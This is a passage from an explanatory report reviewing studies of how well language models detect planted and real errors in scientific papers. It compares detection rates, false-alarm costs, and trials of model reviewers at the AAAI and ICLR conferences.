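Zubeldia and colleagues designed their test to separate the effects of model, prompt and tools. They took 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine learning preprints from one day in July, all too recent to be in the models' training data. They made three altered copies of each paper and planted four errors in each copy: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one "general" error, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the text. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in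 another and blatant in the third. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors.

The experiment tested three models on the same papers with three different prompts. Two were the one-sentence and 978-line prompts described earlier. The third was 471 words long and named the four types of error, but didn't explain in detail how to look for them.

| Share of errors caught | One sentence | 471 words | 978 lines |
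|---|---|---|---|
| **Astrophysics** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% |
| **Machine learning** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 48.9% | 51.1% |

With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5's detection rate for planted errors was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini's in both fields. Most of this gap came from numerical and mathematical errors. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors and 74% of the mathematical ones, while Gemini caught 13% and 2%.

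Gemini did better when the 471-word prompt told it to check the mathematics, catching 40% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics and 80% of those in machine learning. Much of its gap with GPT-5.5 therefore reflects what each model does when simply asked for a review. The rest may reflect ability, since Gemini still trailed GPT-5.5 by 24 points in astrophysics and 30 in machine learning with the longest prompt.

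Changing the model used as a filter can be risky even if the new one is good at other work. A conference that replaced GPT-5.5 with Gemini and kept the one-sentence prompt would miss nearly nine in ten of these errors, up from about four in ten.

Splitting the review into separate tasks also directs a model's attention. Biswas and colleagues tested the staged AAAI system on SPECS, a set of 783 errors that GPT-5.4 had planted in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the system with a single prompt to GPT-5, the same model the system uses. Two people checked whether a reviewer ought to raise the errors in a sample of 35.

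| Part of the paper | Caught with one prompt | Caught by the staged system | Worth raising, according to both checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The system did worst on significance, meaning how the work compares with published research. The significance stage caught 53% of these errors, but the final write-up included only 45%. Some of the planted errors may also have been too small to mention. The checkers agreed that 22 of the 35 sampled errors were worth raising and that nine were minor, and they disagreed about the other four. If the sample is typical, a reviewer that raised every error that mattered and no others would score between 63% and 74%. The staged system's 64% is hard to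 interpret because nobody knows how many of the errors it missed were trivial.

OpenAIReview has the model read one passage at a time, together with the neighbouring text and a running summary of the paper's definitions, equations and claims. Nguyen and colleagues found that this raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 59.8% with a single prompt to 71.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, improved more, from 31.0% to 55.8%.

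### What code, algebra and cited papers add

Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 both alone and in Claude Code, and this comparison shows the effect of running code most clearly. In astrophysics papers, with the longest prompt, the ability to run scripts raised detection of numerical errors from 79% to 91% and of mathematical errors from 55% to 71%. It made no significant difference on the machine learning papers, which had fewer equations to check. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code caught fewer errors than the model alone in both fields.

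Skepthical, the researchers' own system, passes a paper's equations to Wolfram Engine, a program that manipulates symbols by fixed rules, and uses another program to check the units. Even with these tools, it caught 74% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics, the same share as GPT-5.5 with the one-sentence prompt and no tools.

Each Skepthical review contains a general part and separate audits of the mathematics, numbers and citations. When the researchers had Claude trace where each error was identified, only seven of the 31 mathematical errors the reviews found appeared in the mathematics audit. Models found most of the errors just by reading the paper. An algebra check can confirm that one line follows from another, but a derivation can be consistent and still start from the wrong equation. The check does leave a record that a person can inspect and rerun, which helps when someone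 disputes an objection.

Fetching cited papers made the clearest difference, though only in astrophysics. In one planted error, a paper called a well-known limit on cosmic-ray energy a lower bound, when the source it cites gives an upper bound. Skepthical, which fetches cited papers, caught 47% of such citation errors in astrophysics, while none of the other 11 systems caught more than 27%. In machine learning, it caught 53%, but GPT-5.5 and Claude each caught 58% with the longest prompt and without opening any cited papers.

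The results for the two fields differ partly because the citation errors in machine learning were easier to spot. A reader who knew the field could have rejected 14 of the 45 without looking anything up, compared with four of the 45 in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that this explains about a quarter of the improvement for models working alone. They attribute the rest to the models' better knowledge of machine learning research. If so, a filter that doesn't fetch sources will probably do worst in small or new fields, where the models know the literature least. But even a tool that fetches sources can miss errors. Skepthical checks at most 13 cited statements per paper, and most of the citation errors it missed were in statements it hadn't selected.

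A single model with a good short prompt can catch nearly as many errors as Skepthical. Skepthical caught 70.6% of all the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning, against 68.9% and 76.1% for GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt, and neither difference is significant. Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper and took about 24 minutes, while a single model cost around 50 cents and took one or two minutes. However, Skepthical raised far fewer false objections.

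### Which errors get through

Language models usually catch blatant errors more easily than subtle ones, but they often miss blatant ones too. In Zubeldia and colleagues' experiment, the ten better systems caught an average of 9% of the subtle citation errors in astrophysics and 24% of the blatant ones, such as a reversed conclusion. They caught an average of 54% of the subtle numerical errors and 72% of the blatant ones.

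The general errors didn't follow this pattern. In machine learning papers, nine systems caught an average of 71% of the subtle ones, such as typos and repeated words. They caught only 45% of the errors one level up, which included contradictions between methods and results and references to evidence that doesn't exist. One altered astrophysics paper, for example, justified a choice by citing "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere else in it. Missing invented evidence is a much worse failure for a filter than missing a misspelled word, but a detection rate that counts both errors equally hides the difference.

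Nguyen and colleagues found that OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of small changes to equations and numbers. Some of those small changes may not have been real errors, since the doubtful cases in a manual check were mostly altered numbers and empirical claims.

The models in Alharbi's study had more trouble with figures. Neither model caught any of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend. Giving them the figures as well as the text lowered their detection rates and raised the scores they gave. Half of the reviews they wrote without the figures still described them. These models are old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a reviewer has looked at everything in the file.

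Omissions are harder still to catch, because a reviewer can't quote a missing sentence. Litvak deleted material from several of the psychology papers, including a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needed and an explanation of how researchers calculated their main measure. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions like these. Litvak relates this to AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models struggled to identify what was missing from a document even when they also had the original. A reviewer has only the shortened version and must know what the paper should have contained.

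Models can detect some omissions. The staged system caught 75% of the evaluation errors in SPECS, a group that includes missing baselines and metrics. Machine learning reviewers routinely ask for baselines, so models have been trained on many examples of that complaint. But telling a filter to object whenever something seems to be missing would lead to false objections, since the models Kim and colleagues tested often described material as missing when it was in the paper.

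### The price of catching more

Systems that caught more errors in Litvak's test generally also wrote more comments. GPT-5.5, which caught the most, wrote about 51 per paper. Reviewer3, a commercial tool that caught only 30 errors, wrote about 12. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Reviewer3 and another program called coarse mostly did worse than a single prompt, probably because they select only five to ten important comments per paper. A system's detection rate may therefore be low partly because it limits its comments.

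In these studies, a reviewer gets credit for naming the planted error anywhere in the review, but a reviewer used as a filter has to judge which of 51 comments on a paper matter.

The number of comments does give some indication of a paper's quality. Nguyen and colleagues compared highly cited, highlighted or high-scoring conference papers with rejected or low-scoring ones. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 wrote more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs, counting ties as half. But the pairs came from opposite ends of the range, and the papers were from 2021 and 2022, so they may have been in the models' training data. The stronger papers still averaged about 16 comments, compared with 22 for the weaker ones. A cut-off between those averages would misclassify some good papers.

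Of the six studies, only Zubeldia and colleagues' measures false objections. It has every system review the original papers as well, and its false-positive rate is the share of flags that judges call clearly false. In astrophysics, single models had rates of 1–9% with the one-sentence prompt, 17–27% with the 471-word prompt and 3–6% with the longest prompt. The 471-word prompt, a short list of things to check, made GPT-5.5 competitive with Skepthical, but 17% of GPT-5.5's flags were then clearly false, compared with under 3% of Skepthical's. In machine learning, single models had rates between 11% and 23% with the two longer prompts, while Skepthical's rate was 4%.

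Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, judges found 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. A filter that rejected machine learning papers because of mathematical objections would be wrong more often than right, although the same systems are good at finding real mathematical errors.

The rates of false objections are less certain than the detection rates. The model judges agreed closely on whether a review had named a planted error, with correlations of at least 0.90, because they were told what the error was. They agreed less on whether a general objection to an original paper was false, with correlations of only 0.32 to 0.58. The researchers compared the detection verdicts with a person's, but did not check the verdicts on false objections this way.

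Nguyen and colleagues report votes from users of a public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Users voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments they saw, 407 in favour and 283 against. A language model attributed 109 of the negative votes to false objections, the most common reason, and 49 to trivial ones. These votes don't give a false-positive rate, because users voted on only 2.5% of the comments. People who answered the AAAI survey also complained about too much emphasis on minor issues.

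### Combining reviewers

Litvak found that all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, compared with 71 for the best one. The general-purpose models together caught 91. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems. Refine.ink, a commercial service that costs about $50 per paper, caught only 57 errors, but it caught more of the errors the best model missed than any other system did.

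The remaining seven errors are still more than one would expect if the systems missed errors independently. Multiplying the miss rates of the 11 systems that Litvak lists (0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 and so on) gives about a 1 in 6,500 chance that all of them would miss a given error, so together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Some errors are clearly harder than others for all of these systems.

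Nguyen and colleagues found a smaller gain. Six models running OpenAIReview together caught 83.3% of the errors, about 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 alone. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test, Skepthical was the best system at catching citation errors, and Claude Code was the best at catching numerical errors. For each of these types of error, the correlation between the two systems' finds was only about 0.04, so knowing which errors one had caught barely helped predict which the other would catch.

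The drawback of combining reviewers is a much longer list of objections. Litvak's 11 systems wrote 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. Someone who wanted to find all 93 errors would have to search through those comments.

### How much planted errors can tell us

Models did most of the planting and judging in these studies, and people checked only samples of their work.

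| Study | Who planted the errors | Who judged the reviews | Checks on the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 | Text comparison, or the planting model | People judged 110 of 118 valid |
| Biswas and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | Two people found 22 of 35 worth raising |
| Alharbi | Pixtral-Large | Pixtral-Large | A review of whether each was detectable |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Text comparison and Gemini 3 Flash | People judged 33 of 40 valid |
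| Zubeldia and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Three models from different developers | A program checked that each edit changed the text |
| Litvak | Litvak, working with Claude | A language model | Spot checks |

A model judging reviews might favour those written by models from its own family. Zubeldia and colleagues tested for this by comparing each judge with the other two on the same reviews. Judges credited reviewers from their own family with finding slightly fewer planted errors than the other judges did, by 1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning. One of the researchers checked 132 of the judging panel's verdicts on a single paper without seeing them first, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a reviewer with finding an error and the researcher disagreed, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

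Alharbi's design is more open to this kind of problem, because Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged the reviews. Pixtral also caught more errors than Qwen. In a human check of 63 verdicts, agreement was 92% overall and slightly lower for Pixtral's own reviews.

Planting the errors could distort the results more than judging does. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model asked to invent errors may choose ones that models tend to notice. Their audit shows that most of the planted errors were real errors, but not that scientists make errors of that kind. The test can't include errors that no model would think of, and a filter is most likely to miss those.

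An error planted in one sentence also usually contradicts the rest of the paper, and a reviewer can catch the contradiction without knowing which side is right. A real mistake may run through the whole analysis and leave the paper consistent. If the researchers who studied collusion had actually given bids a bonus of 0.1, their simulations would have used that rule and their results would have matched it. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to know that the rule was a poor model of a real conference.

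A reviewer's detection rate also depends on the mix of errors. Litvak sampled evenly across categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. If the errors that models miss are the common ones, a reviewer that catches 71% in the test could catch a far smaller share in practice. Litvak considers using the detection rates to correct for this. Suppose reviewers catch 10% of some kind of error and find five of them in a sample of real papers. The sample then probably contains about 50. But if reviewers catch none of a certain kind, they find zero whether the papers contain five or 500, so the correction fails for the errors that a filter would miss entirely. Testing reviewers on errors that were already in papers avoids some of these problems, but those errors are harder to identify.

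Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so current reviewers probably catch more errors, but the improvement has not been steady. With extra reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 56 of Litvak's 100 errors in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 caught 71 in June. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59, while Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 and wrote fewer comments. Litvak cautions that differences of a few errors mean little, but a newer model can't be assumed to be a better reviewer without a test.

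## Tests on errors that were already in papers

Scientists leave a public record of some of their mistakes when they withdraw papers, publish corrections and answer critics on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Researchers can measure how well a model detects errors by giving it one of these papers without the correction and checking whether it finds the error that the authors later admitted. To measure precision, they can run a model on published papers that nobody has complained about and ask experts to check what it flags.

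Neither design reveals errors that nobody has found, because retraction notices cover only errors that someone noticed, and the experts check only what the model flags.

### Papers that authors corrected or withdrew

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test called SPOT from 83 papers with 91 errors. They collected withdrawn preprints and PubPeer comments, and kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could identify it from the paper alone. Those authors corrected 59 of the errors and retracted their papers over the other 32. The papers span ten fields, including mathematics, biology and materials science. Wrong equations or proofs make up 37 of the errors, reused or manipulated images 27, and mismatches between text, tables and figures 18. The other nine concern statistics, materials or experimental set-up.

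Each model received the full text and images and had to list every error with its location. These are averages over eight runs:

| Model | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 2.0% |

A model found different errors from run to run. When an error counted as found if any of four runs caught it, o3's rate rose to 37.8%, whereas repeated runs added nothing in Litvak's test. The models also missed very different kinds of errors. Over four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images and less than 5% of the equation errors.

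The low precision figures don't show how many of the criticisms were true. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that SPOT counts every criticism that doesn't match its list of errors as false, even a correct one. Most of the papers have only one listed error. A reviewer that found all 91 listed errors, plus three more real errors in every paper, would get a precision of 27%.

Son and colleagues had experts look for such cases in a few withdrawn papers. The experts found only one, a surface area in square centimetres that should have been in square metres. The other flags that Son and colleagues discuss were mistaken. In a mathematics paper with a fatal gap in two theorems, o3 and Gemini criticized only the section that the gap did not affect. In a chemistry paper, o3 objected that the recommended acid concentration was far below the one in the experiments, but it had compared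 the concentration in the final mixture with that of the acid before mixing.

Newer models do much better on part of this test. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). The Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

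The tool divides a paper into segments and uses more computing power on the harder ones. Separate agents check each segment with access to the whole paper. A final agent then merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web for signs of invented papers or theorems. In a paper on Banach spaces, a single call to Gemini accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

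The 89.7% is not comparable with o3's 21.1%, which covers all of SPOT, including the images. A closer comparison is o3's 34.6% on 48 cases that a reader could detect from the text alone. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient judge, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, though one of the researchers checked each verdict. Son and colleagues used recent papers so that they wouldn't be in models' training data, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer, and its training data may include some of the papers or their withdrawal notices.

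Jayaram and colleagues report no precision for this test, but they surveyed authors who had used earlier versions of the tool before submitting to two conferences. At one conference, 55.8% of 124 respondents called the feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact, and at the other, 64.8% of 733 did.

In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) ran a larger test on 245 withdrawn preprints, mostly in mathematics and physics. Each model could report up to five critical problems per paper. A model scored a hit if both judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, agreed that one of these problems was the authors' stated reason for withdrawing the paper.

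The best model, o3, scored a hit on 48.2% of the papers when it read the PDF and 50.6% when it read the source code of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored a hit on 11.0% with the PDF and 24.1% with the source code, and it reported no problems in 64.9% of the PDFs. A filter could therefore pass a flawed paper because of the file format the model reads.

The judges disagreed a great deal. As the only judge, Gemini would have given o3 a hit on 80.4% of the PDFs, while o3 would have given itself a hit on 50.2%. In one case, a model objected to an unnumbered equation and the authors' notice mentioned an error in equation 13. Gemini judged that these were very probably the same equation.

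Zhang and Abernethy also asked the judges whether each flag was true, even if it didn't match the notice. Both judges accepted between 23% and 36% of each model's flags, including 29.5% of o3's. No expert checked these verdicts.

### What withdrawn papers leave out

Both studies told the models to look for errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that the results therefore measure a model's raw ability rather than the performance of a review system. Alharbi's experiment suggests that the same models would find fewer errors if asked for an ordinary review.

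Both test sets also exclude errors that a reader can't detect from the paper alone. Zhang and Abernethy removed cases that involved faulty code or unreliable raw data, and Son and colleagues removed images copied from other papers. A filter that reads only the manuscript would let through many papers with these errors, but the detection rates don't include them.

The models are also old. A Russian news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), describes a test of 15 newer models on papers about clinical trials. The models found between 53% and 99% of the methodological errors, while human reviewers found about 27%.

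Every paper in SPOT and in Zhang and Abernethy's set is flawed, so these tests can't show how often a filter would stop a sound paper. Some evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), in which three open models claimed that most published articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". One of them, Gemma 3 27B, claimed this of almost all the articles. A manual check found that some of the claims were wrong and others were correct but concerned minor errors, such as a missing decimal point.

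### Searching published papers for new errors

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, searched 2,500 published machine learning papers for errors, whether or not anyone had reported them. They sampled 1,600 papers from ICLR (2018–2025), 500 from NeurIPS (2021–2025) and 400 from the journal TMLR (2022–2025). Their checker first has GPT-5 list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. A second GPT-5 call rechecks each one, removes false alarms and marks as "substantive" any mistake that could change a result or mislead a reader.

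The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and the number rose over time:

| Venue | Flags per paper, first year | Flags per paper, 2025 | Papers with a substantive flag, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

Longer papers have more room for mistakes, so the researchers repeated the NeurIPS analysis on only the first ten pages of each paper. The number of flags still rose. But flags are not confirmed errors, so the trend could be misleading if false alarms also became more common.

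To measure precision, the researchers sampled 60 papers with at least one substantive flag and divided them among themselves. They checked all 316 flags and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Of the confirmed mistakes, the researchers considered 86 substantive and the checker had marked 76 as substantive, with 62 in both groups. A filter that acted only on flags the checker marked as substantive would have missed 24 of the mistakes the researchers considered substantive.

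Some of the mistakes were serious. One paper used a ratio to compare a policy that always picks a single action with one that spreads its choices over a continuous range, but the ratio doesn't exist in that case. The error invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. Other mistakes hardly mattered, such as giving the number of optimization steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table.

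The 83.2% may not apply to all 2,500 papers, because the sample included only papers with a substantive flag. The people who built the checker also judged its flags, and they knew where the flags came from. Many false alarms came from unusual notation or misread files. In one case, the text-recognition software dropped a square root, and the checker reported the resulting formula as an error.

The checker found only 60% of the errors that the researchers planted in a separate test, so it must have missed some in the published papers. It still flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of those papers, so a filter based on it would need a severity threshold even if every flagged mistake were real.

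Smaller searches have had very different results. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a proof from his own 2023 paper, where a co-author had already noticed the problem. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

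An audit of astrophysics with Claude Opus 5.5 reported 872 "major errors" in 659 papers. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first claim on the list was that a paper had overstated how well its simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and did not consider it an error. Durrett concludes that people ended up spending time correcting the AI's mistakes. A few examples aren't enough to estimate what share of the 872 claims are correct, but they show that experts can disagree with a model about what counts as an error.

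### When the answer key is wrong

All these measurements rely on some human judgement being correct, but experts make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists, who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

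If five of the 50 answers in a specialist's key were wrong, a perfect model would appear to score 90%. Researchers will notice this only if they investigate disagreements instead of counting them as the model's failures. Even then, they will miss cases where the model and the specialist made the same mistake.

*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found a few errors in the problems and official solutions of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. The researchers confirmed the errors and found no earlier public mention of them.

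Another problem with answer keys based on withdrawn papers is that authors may describe their error vaguely or give the wrong reason for withdrawing. Zhang and Abernethy warn that this could limit the score of even a very good model. If the withdrawal notice places the error in Lemma 2 but it is actually in Lemma 4, a model that finds it gets no credit.

Some of the 53 flags that the researchers rejected in *To Err Is Human* may have been correct, and some of the 263 they confirmed may have been wrong. Specialists can settle a dispute over a calculation by redoing it, but not a dispute over whether a simulation matches observations well enough.

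### What false alarms cost in reading time

A filter's precision determines how much time experts waste checking what it flags. If a share *p* of the flags are correct, they check (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* false alarms for every real error they find. None of these studies measured how long a check takes, so suppose it takes half an hour.

| Source of the precision figure | Precision | False alarms per real error | Hours spent on them |
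|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, GPT-5 checker | 83.2% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Zhang and Abernethy, o3 | 29.5% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Son and colleagues, o3 | 6.1% | 15.4 | 7.7 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because it counts any real error outside SPOT's list as a false alarm. The half hour of checking also varies by field. Castillo-Ramirez can check a concrete counterexample in a few minutes, but confirming that every proof in a paper is correct could take him weeks.

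Most of the real errors in the first row are minor, so finding the substantive ones takes more time than it first appears. Checking all 316 flags would take 158 hours and find 86 substantive mistakes. Experts would spend about 27 of those hours on false alarms and 88 on minor mistakes, or 1.3 hours on the two combined for every substantive mistake they found. If the checker raised 4.7 flags on each of the 22,977 papers that AAAI's system reviewed, checking them all would take around 54,000 hours.

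Running a model repeatedly to catch more errors can greatly increase the time people spend checking its output. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten issues per run, with a 10% chance that one of them is a critical error. After ten runs, someone has to go through about 100 issues to find one such error. Checking the other 99 at half an hour each takes almost 50 hours.

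Precision also falls when flawed papers are rare, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a filter flags 60% of flawed papers and 10% of sound ones, with one objection per paper, and an expert needs 30 minutes to dismiss a false alarm. If 200 of 1,000 papers are flawed, the filter flags 120 flawed papers and 80 sound ones, and experts spend 20 minutes on false alarms for each flawed paper they find. If only 20 are flawed, it flags 12 flawed papers and 98 sound ones, and experts spend about four hours on false alarms for each flawed paper they find. An editor who rejected all 110 flagged papers unread to save that time would reject 98 sound papers.

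## Trials at conferences and in literature screening

The large conferences that have tried model reviewers have used them as advisers, so people still read the papers. Researchers who compile systematic reviews have gone further and tested models that discard studies before anyone reads them.

### A model review for every paper

AAAI ran its trial between August and November 2025. OpenAI donated the computing credits for the staged system's 22,977 reviews. The organizers put the first 30% of the papers through the main stages and inspected the output by hand before processing the rest.

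Biswas and colleagues describe a two-phase process. In the first phase, each paper received a clearly labelled model review in addition to its human reviews. Senior committee members, who could use all the reviews, then decided which papers should continue. AAAI also relied on these members to flag bias and ethical violations in the model's text. Papers that continued got more human reviews in the second phase, and their authors could reply to every criticism, including the model's.

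Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase could not reply. A false objection from the model was most dangerous in that phase because only a committee member could dismiss it. AAAI kept this arrangement for its 2027 conference, with two reviews and one model review in the first phase and no author response for papers rejected then.

Authors and committee members could rate any review they saw, human or model, by scoring their agreement with a series of statements from −2 to 2. AAAI received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about model reviews. On average, respondents rated model reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The table shows the five criteria with the largest differences in favor of model reviews and the three on which human reviews scored higher.

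| Criterion | Model's lead over human reviews, in points |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | −0.22 |
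| Not overemphasizing minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents thought the model was better at finding technical errors but also more likely to make them. In 320 written comments, the most common complaint about the model reviews was that the model judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. A filter needs that judgement to rank sound papers.

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the model reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Committee members also answered questions about what the model added to the human reviews:

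| Statement about the model review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points a human reviewer would likely have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

The first two answers support using both kinds of reviewer. The second is also a reason to be cautious about using the model alone, because about half of the respondents thought it had overlooked something a person would probably have noticed. They didn't rate how serious the overlooked points were, so we can't tell how many would have changed a decision.

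The 13.8% figure means that most committee members kept their own view of the paper, so the model had far less influence than a filter would have. But if the same share held across the conference, the model changed at least one reader's view of about 3,000 papers. Nobody has checked whether those changes were for the better.

### Who answered the survey

The AAAI survey was voluntary, and most people did not respond. It drew 2,009 responses about model reviews, so at least 91% of those reviews received no rating. Authors sent 575 of these responses, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may differ from those who did not respond. People with strong feelings for or against AI had more reason to answer.

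*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed reviewers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where this kind of bias could be checked because the conference had given its best reviewers a Gold award. Gold reviewers made up 41% of those who answered the question about awards, but only 25% of all reviewers. If AAAI's respondents were also unusually conscientious, they may have been better than their colleagues at spotting the model's mistakes, and less in need of its help.

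The labels may also have affected the ratings, because respondents knew which review came from a model. Authors favoured the model reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because only human reviewers had scored the papers and disappointed authors could blame only them. This can't be the whole explanation, because authors of accepted papers also rated the model reviews as more thorough.

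### A randomized trial at ICLR

Every paper at AAAI got a model review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews affected decisions. ICLR 2025 had a comparison group, but its model commented on the human reviews instead of the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2026.

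Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly split the papers into three equal groups. The model would comment on every review of a paper in the first group, half of each paper's reviews in the second and none in the third. In total, 22,467 reviews were selected for comments and 22,364 were not.

The system looked for three faults in a review: vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It waited an hour after a reviewer submitted a review so that the reviewer could make small corrections. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 then read the review with the paper, and each drafted comments. Further calls to the same model merged the drafts, removed wrong or trivial comments and put the rest into a standard format. The system posted the comments only if they passed four automatic tests, including one that checked whether they made a constructive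 suggestion. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The model's comment cited a table in the paper with results for Llama 2-7B, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Such corrections were rare because the model had to be certain and quote the passage the reviewer had missed. Most comments were requests for reviewers to make a vague point more specific.

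Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. The 26.6% figure excludes 3,521 selected reviews that got no comments, mostly because the model found nothing to improve. If reviewers revised none of those, the rate for all selected reviews was 22.4%, still more than double the control rate.

The other effects were smaller:

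| Average | Selected for comments | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review | 21 | 7 |
| Length of the authors' reply, in words | 855 | 807 |
| Length of the reviewer's answer, in words | 116 | 110 |

To test whether the revised reviews were better and not just longer, two researchers compared 100 of them with the originals without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time, but the sample included only reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the model's suggestions. Reviewers adopted about 18% of all suggestions, so the 89% applies to the reviews the system affected most. In their summary for the conference's blog, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar give the 89% without mentioning this restriction.

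The trial found no significant effect on acceptance. The conference accepted 32.3% of the roughly 7,700 papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the roughly 3,850 with none. These figures are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about three percentage points. Zou and Thakkar say the result fits the purpose of the system, which was to improve the discussion without arguing for or against a paper. Thakkar and colleagues had designed it not to add new criticisms, so the trial provides little evidence about a model that finds errors itself.

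Reviewers themselves were less impressed than one would expect from the 89%. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people who had received the comments and interviewed nine of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents gave the comments an average of 4.24 for usefulness and 3.88 for constructiveness, neither significantly different from neutral. Some who did not revise their reviews said the comments were redundant or concerned only wording, and one who did revise reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise.

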